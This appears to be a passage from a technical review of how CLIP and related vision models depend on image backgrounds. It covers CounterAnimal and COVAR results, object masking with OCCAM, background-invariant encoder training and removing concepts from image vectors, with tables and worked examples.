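On COVAR, the background drives a larger share of errors for all four SigLIP 2 models than for any other model except the DataComp-1B ViT-B/32. This doesn't always mean that they make more such errors. On new backgrounds, the SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 at 384 pixels gets 35.9% of the pictures wrong, and 19.8% of those errors are background-driven, which is 7.1% of all pictures. For the older SigLIP ViT-B/16, the figure is 7.0% of all pictures. SigLIP 2 has mainly removed other errors, so the background's share of the remaining ones is higher. The DataComp-1B ViT-B/32 does make more background-driven errors, in 16.3% of all pictures. Raising the resolution of the SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 from 384 to 512 pixels changes little.

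Agarwal and colleagues conclude that larger models do not necessarily rely less on backgrounds and that filtered training data helps. With smaller objects, background-driven errors among the LAION-2B models fall slightly as model size increases, from 24.8% of all pictures for the ViT-L/14 to 21.7% for the ViT-bigG/14. *From What to How* found a clearer benefit of size, with larger CLIP models consistently better at telling true pictures of a class from pictures that contained only its spurious features. On COVAR, the evidence for filtering is mixed. With smaller objects, DataComp-1B's ViT-L/14 has a lower background-driven share than LAION-2B's (30.2% against 35.5%), but OpenAI's has a similar share (30.1%), and DataComp-1B's ViT-B/32 has the highest of all 18 models.

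### Editing artefacts

If Emu2 changed the objects along with the backgrounds, some of COVAR's 23.78-point drop is not due to the backgrounds. Emu2 was instructed to keep the foreground subject intact, and 41 people rated how well the edited pictures preserved the main object at 4.86 out of 5 on average, which rules out gross damage. But a person can find a lizard well preserved even if its scales have changed, and the scales may distinguish an alligator lizard from the other lizards in ImageNet. Besides the water ouzel, the only animals with drops above 50 points are the alligator lizard and the slug, and recognizing either could depend on fine texture.

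Comparing the edited pictures with one another would avoid most of this problem. Emu2 edited all of them, but only some of the 20 backgrounds suit the object. If CLIP recognised slugs much better on the forest floor than in the living room, the background would be the likely reason. If it did equally badly on both, the editing would be the cause.

The other changes probably add more artefacts. A program called Zero123++ generated the new viewpoints from a single photograph, including sides of the object not visible in it. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, added the extra scenery around the smaller objects. Some combinations are also absurd, such as a dishwasher in the open sea, whereas CounterAnimal's backgrounds are all places where someone photographed the animal.

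### Classifying the animal without its background

In April 2025, Rubinstein and colleagues published OCCAM (object-centric classification with applied masks), a procedure that leaves the animal as it was and removes everything else. A segmentation model, HQES, outlines all the objects in a photograph. For each outline, OCCAM paints the rest of the picture grey, crops the picture to a square around the object and enlarges it to full size. It then tries to select the picture that shows the animal, and CLIP classifies that one.

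Rubinstein and colleagues chose the outline in two ways. The label-free method takes the outline for which five CLIP models are, on average, most certain of their answers. The other takes the outline that gives the correct label the highest probability. This second method can inflate accuracy because it uses the correct label, which a real classifier would not have, to pick the picture that CLIP is most likely to get right. The table shows results from both methods for OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

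| Test | Score | No mask | Mask chosen without the label | Mask chosen with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterAnimal | accuracy drop | 15.0 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| Waterbirds | worst group | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars | worst group | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-9, mixed backgrounds | accuracy | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D, unusual backgrounds | accuracy | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

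(ImageNet-9 pastes objects from nine broad classes onto backgrounds from other classes. ImageNet-D uses an image generator to create scenes such as plates in a swimming pool.)

On Waterbirds, masking adds 12.4 points when the label is used to choose the outline, but only 3.2 points without it. Choosing the outline is the weak step. When Rubinstein and colleagues took the outline with the highest confidence for any class, the score fell to 78.6%, below the score without masks. Using the label seems to find the bird and not just helpful scenery, since it picked something other than the bird in only 5 of 100 pictures they inspected. Hand-made outlines of the birds gave 96.7%, almost the same as the 96.0% for outlines chosen with the label.

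Without masks, Rubinstein and colleagues report a Waterbirds score of 83.6%, far above the 34.0% that Yang and colleagues measured for a similar CLIP model. Rubinstein and colleagues have CLIP choose among the names of the 200 bird species in the source photographs instead of between "landbird" and "waterbird", and they count the answer as a land or sea bird according to the species. Much of the low score in earlier work therefore seems to come from those two labels, either because the word "water" matches the scenery or because CLIP hasn't learned which birds the labels include.

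### The drop that remains after masking

On CounterAnimal, masking the background reduces the accuracy drop from 15.0 points to 8.8 without the label and 8.5 with it, so knowing the label makes almost no difference. Masking therefore removes about 40% of the drop, much more than the tenth estimated from Agarwal and colleagues' maps, though those were for a different CLIP model. Masking has the advantage of removing both the grass that misleads CLIP and the snow that helps it.

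OCCAM not only paints the background grey but also enlarges the animal to fill the picture, so a distant pelican and a close one end up the same size. COVAR suggests that size matters a great deal, so some of the 40% improvement could come from the enlargement. Cropping the photographs the same way without painting anything grey would show how much.

The remaining 8.5 to 8.8 points also do not prove that the rest of the drop has other causes. Grass and branches cut into the animal's outline, and a segmentation model may have more trouble with a brown fox in dry grass than with a white one on snow. But segmentation errors seem unlikely to explain most of the remainder, since masking does not remove differences in pose, coat colour and species, or the effect of having chosen the groups by a model's errors. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may be about 8 to 10 points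 harder for reasons other than the background.

The drop also depends on the quality of the outlines. With FT-Dinosaur, a model that learned to separate objects without labelled outlines, it only falls to 13.1 points without the label and 12.7 with it. AlphaCLIP still receives the background along with the outline, and its drop falls from 17.0 points to 16.4 without the label and 15.2 with it. The label-chosen outlines also raise its accuracy on the easy group from 79.0% to 84.4%. Based on the line for ImageNet-trained models, a rise of that size would normally reduce the drop by about 3.5 points, so AlphaCLIP's reduction of 1.8 is no evidence that it relies less on the background.

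Rubinstein and colleagues repeated the test with the other CLIP models from the original CounterAnimal paper, using the label to choose the outlines. The drop stayed above 5 points for every model. Masking barely changed it for two of the strongest, the DataComp-1B ViT-L/14 (around 10 points) and the DFN-5B ViT-H/14 (around 6). After masking, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and the DataComp-1B model of the same size had similar drops, although they were about 5 points apart before. Filtered data may have made the DataComp-1B model less reliant on backgrounds, although effective robustness gave little sign of this. Enlarging the animal could also have helped the weaker model more.

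### The same tests on ImageNet-trained models

The masks and maps do not show whether CLIP relies on backgrounds more than ImageNet-trained models do, because both groups of researchers tested only CLIP models with them on CounterAnimal. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) made such a comparison on ImageNet photographs by adding random noise only to the regions that show a spurious feature. The results for the loggerhead turtle's background were as follows.

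| Model | Original photographs | Noise on the background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 23.1% | 73.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 89.2% | 53.8% | 35.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 84.6% | 30.8% | 53.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 76.9% | 46.2% | 30.8 |

CLIP loses more than the ordinary ViT-B/32 but less than the ResNet-50. The loggerhead also has one of the larger drops on CounterAnimal, so the background plausibly affects CLIP's answer for this class. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 65 photographs of one class, and noise can disturb a model in ways that a beach does not.

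Running OCCAM's masked photographs through the ImageNet-trained models would be a much better test. If masking reduced a CLIP model's drop to that of an ImageNet-trained model with the same encoder design, and didn't change the ImageNet-trained model's drop, the background would explain CLIP's larger drop. If masking reduced both drops by the same amount, the difference would have to come from something else, such as CLIP's less accurate representation of the class names.

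## Methods tested on CounterAnimal for reducing background reliance

Masking removes the background from a photograph before CLIP processes it. Other methods leave the photograph unchanged and try to remove the background from the image vector. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, May 2026) and *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, May 2026) test this second approach on CounterAnimal, and both use some of its photographs to train classifiers.

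### Training an encoder to ignore the background

Zaazou and Thomas's method, BAP (background-invariant anchor pre-training), relies on the observation that an image encoder's vector for an object on a background is close to the sum of its vectors for the object and the background alone. On 300,000 pictures of objects pasted onto scenes, the cosine between that vector and the sum averaged 0.82 for a CLIP ViT-B/16, 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.72 for an ImageNet-trained model. They suggest this could explain why CLIP relies on backgrounds. However, CLIP's image vectors all point in broadly similar directions, which raises such cosines whatever the pictures show.

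If the vectors do add up, averaging over many backgrounds should cancel what is particular to each one:

anchor ≈ animal + average background

The average background is the same for every animal, so it can't help to tell them apart. BAP uses this in two steps. First, the original encoder computes vectors for a cut-out bird on 10 random scenes, and their average becomes the bird's anchor. Then training adjusts the encoder so that the same bird on other random scenes gets a vector close to its anchor, by lowering

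loss = 1 − cos(vector of the new picture, anchor)

Zaazou and Thomas used about 5,000 cut-out birds from CUB, the dataset that also supplied the birds in Waterbirds, and excluded any that appear in the Waterbirds test set. They left the text encoder unchanged.

The averaging matters less than the second step. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.1% with anchors made from a single scene, which still contain that scene's background, and 92.1% with anchors made from 16 scenes.

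### Two birds with swapped backgrounds

Zaazou and Thomas set two tasks on CounterAnimal, telling bramblings from bulbuls and telling ptarmigans from prairie chickens. In the training photographs, every ptarmigan is on snow and every prairie chicken is on grass. Most of the test photographs swap these backgrounds.

They kept the BAP encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its vectors. On both tasks, worst-group accuracy was more than 10 points higher than with the original encoder. To check whether the extra pictures alone explained the gain, they also trained an encoder on the same pasted birds with ordinary labels. On bramblings and bulbuls, this control averaged 86.8% with CLIP and 85.2% with SigLIP 2, compared with 93.2% for BAP. On ptarmigans and prairie chickens, it averaged 67.0% with CLIP and 75.7% with SigLIP 2, compared with 83.8% for BAP. So exposure to more backgrounds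 doesn't explain all of BAP's gain.

Ptarmigans lose their white plumage in summer, so a classifier in the ptarmigan task could learn that the white bird is the ptarmigan and fail on grass without using the background. The brambling task doesn't have this flaw. The ptarmigan training set is also small. Zaigrajew and colleagues list only 57 photographs of ptarmigans on snow, and holding out a fifth for the test leaves about 46 for training. The fine-tuned models' scores in these tasks typically had a standard deviation of 4 to 9 points over ten runs.

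Another experiment by Zaazou and Thomas shows why methods need to be tested on natural photographs. They replaced the anchors with two arbitrary directions, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%, but average accuracy fell to 23.1% on bramblings and bulbuls and to 14.7% on ptarmigans and prairie chickens.

They think that this encoder may have forgotten how to recognise unfamiliar birds. Forgetting can't fully explain accuracy far below 50%, because a classifier with no useful information would be right about half the time. The encoder usually chose the wrong bird, as it would if it had learned to go by the background. It had apparently learned to ignore backgrounds in pasted pictures but not in real ones.

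BAP also has drawbacks. It reduced CLIP's accuracy in recognising pictures of oceans from 81% to 1%, and of rainforests from 79% to 5%. Fine-tuning the whole encoder on Waterbirds afterwards largely undid the benefit, so Zaazou and Thomas recommend keeping the encoder fixed. The method needs cut-outs from the right broad category. Training on vehicles also helped with trucks, which were not among the cut-outs. But the only test on CounterAnimal covers four kinds of bird, so it is unknown whether training on birds would help CLIP with polar bears.

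### Shortcuts from pretraining and from adaptation

CLIP can acquire a background shortcut at two stages. In pretraining, it can learn from web data to associate the name "ptarmigan" with snow. In adaptation, a classifier trained on top of CLIP can learn the same association from the new examples. The original CounterAnimal test measures shortcuts learned in pretraining, since Wang and colleagues chose and tested the groups with CLIP models that had no further training.

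In the two-bird tasks, a classifier can learn to associate snow with ptarmigans from the training photographs. A CLIP model that had never associated the two could therefore still fail, just as the models fine-tuned on ColoredCOCO came to rely on colours that had hardly affected them before. Because the photographs don't indicate whether the label refers to the bird or the snow, the result depends mainly on which of the two a classifier can detect more easily from the image vectors.

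Results on Waterbirds show how much the adaptation stage matters. The table gives worst-group accuracy for a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B.

| Classifier | Original encoder | Encoder after BAP |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, from the class names | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Trained, background matches the bird in 95% of pictures | 61.6% | 92.1% |
| Trained, background matches the bird in all pictures | 24.5% | 91.8% |

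The original encoder is the same in all three rows, so the fall to 24.5% comes entirely from the classifier's training data. A researcher who saw only that score could greatly overestimate the shortcut that CLIP had learned from the web. BAP helps in every row because it weakens the background information that both kinds of shortcut depend on.

Zaazou and Thomas also report zero-shot results on CounterAnimal, which are closer to the original question. BAP raised SigLIP 2's worst-group accuracy on bramblings and bulbuls from 36.3% to 56.7%. DIAL, which removes background features from the vectors without using labels, reached 42.0%. BAP's improvement is large, but 56.7% is only slightly better than guessing between two names. As on Waterbirds, a general bias towards one of the names could also explain part of the low starting score.

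### Removing a background from the vector

*SwordBench* compares methods for removing a concept, such as snow, from image vectors without retraining the encoder. Each method looks for a direction in the vectors that stands for the concept. A simple one subtracts the average vector of pictures without snow from the average vector of pictures with snow. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the vector of a picture, the corrected vector is

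h′ = h − (v · h) v

In the toy example, the third number represents snow, so v is (0, 0, 1). The bear on snow has the vector h = (2, 1, 1), so v · h is 1. Subtracting 1 × (0, 0, 1) from h leaves (2, 1, 0), which is the vector of the bear on grass.

Zaigrajew and colleagues train a small classifier on uncorrected vectors from CLIP, SigLIP 2 or DINOv2, then measure how its accuracy changes when they correct the vectors. They split CounterAnimal's easy group 9 to 1 into training and validation photographs and test on the hard group. They merge similar backgrounds, so grass, shrubs and trees all become "green". Their version has 37 of the 45 animals, with 5,485 photographs for training, 610 for validation and 4,679 for testing. The cheetah and the African hunting dog are among the missing animals, probably because their two backgrounds, grass and trees, now have the same label.

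This split also tests adaptation more than pretraining. The classifier learns to recognise polar bears from 112 photographs, all taken on snow, and is then tested on polar bears on grass. Unlike the two-bird tasks, the split has many kinds of animal on each kind of background. Snow alone can't identify the polar bear, because Arctic foxes and ptarmigans are on snow too.

However, the split makes it difficult to find a direction for the background alone. All 329 training photographs labelled "snow" show polar bears, Arctic foxes, ptarmigans or centipedes, and none of these animals appears on any other background in training. (The label also covers white backgrounds, which presumably explains the centipedes.) The direction that separates snow from other backgrounds therefore also separates these four animals from the other 33. Three of the four are white on snow, so removing that direction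 could remove information about white fur and feathers as well as snow.

Zaigrajew and colleagues had this problem on Waterbirds, where directions found from random pictures represented the bird instead of the background. They solved it by comparing pictures of the same type of bird on land and on water. This isn't possible with CounterAnimal's easy group alone, because each animal there has only one background. Some of the hard photographs would have to be set aside to find the directions, leaving the rest for testing.

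*SwordBench* measures unwanted side effects as "collateral damage", the change in accuracy on pictures that never contained the concept. On face photographs with DINOv2, removing a concept by the difference of averages changed this accuracy by 15.3 points on average. The change was 0.02 points with directions from a linear support vector machine, which separates the two sets of pictures by the widest gap.

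Even a perfect direction would correct only some errors, because removing grass from a polar bear's vector doesn't restore the missing snow.

### A smaller drop with lower accuracy

The toy example also shows how removing a background can eliminate the accuracy drop without correcting any answers. Suppose a researcher removes snow from the image vectors but leaves the text vector for "polar bear" at (2, 1, 2). The bear on snow now has the same vector as the bear on grass, and CLIP labels both "brown bear". The drop falls from 100 points to zero because CLIP now gets the easy photograph wrong too. Removing snow from the text vectors as well would make both answers right.

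A test on UrbanCars gave a similar result. In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared their own method for correcting CLIP with several others, including TBD, which switches off parts of the image encoder. Their method estimates how much the background alone contributes to each label's score, subtracts part of that contribution, and combines the result with scores for the same object in other, imagined scenes. The table gives the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 in percent. The average also includes pictures with an unusual second object.

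| Method | Usual surroundings | Unusual background | Drop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without repair | 82.0 | 37.2 | 44.8 | 63.1 |
| TBD | 58.0 | 50.8 | 7.2 | 53.9 |
| Peng and colleagues, scenes from text | 89.6 | 48.0 | 41.6 | 71.9 |

TBD reduces the drop by 37.6 points, far more than any other method, but 24 of those points come from lower accuracy on usual backgrounds. Its scores of 50.8% and 58.0% are not much better than guessing between the two possible labels. The method of Peng and colleagues hardly changes the drop, but it makes CLIP about 8 points more accurate on usual backgrounds and 11 points more accurate on unusual ones.

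A method can shrink the drop between the easy and hard groups and raise effective robustness while making the model worse at recognising animals on both kinds of background. Suppose a method lowered the accuracy of the LAION-2B ViT-B/16 on CounterAnimal from 73% to 60% on the easy group and from 53% to 45% on the hard group. The drop would shrink from 20 points to 15. The line for ImageNet-trained models predicts a hard accuracy of only 38% for a model with 60% on the easy group, so effective robustness would rise from −1.9 to about +7 points. A method therefore has to raise accuracy on the hard group without a large loss on the easy one.
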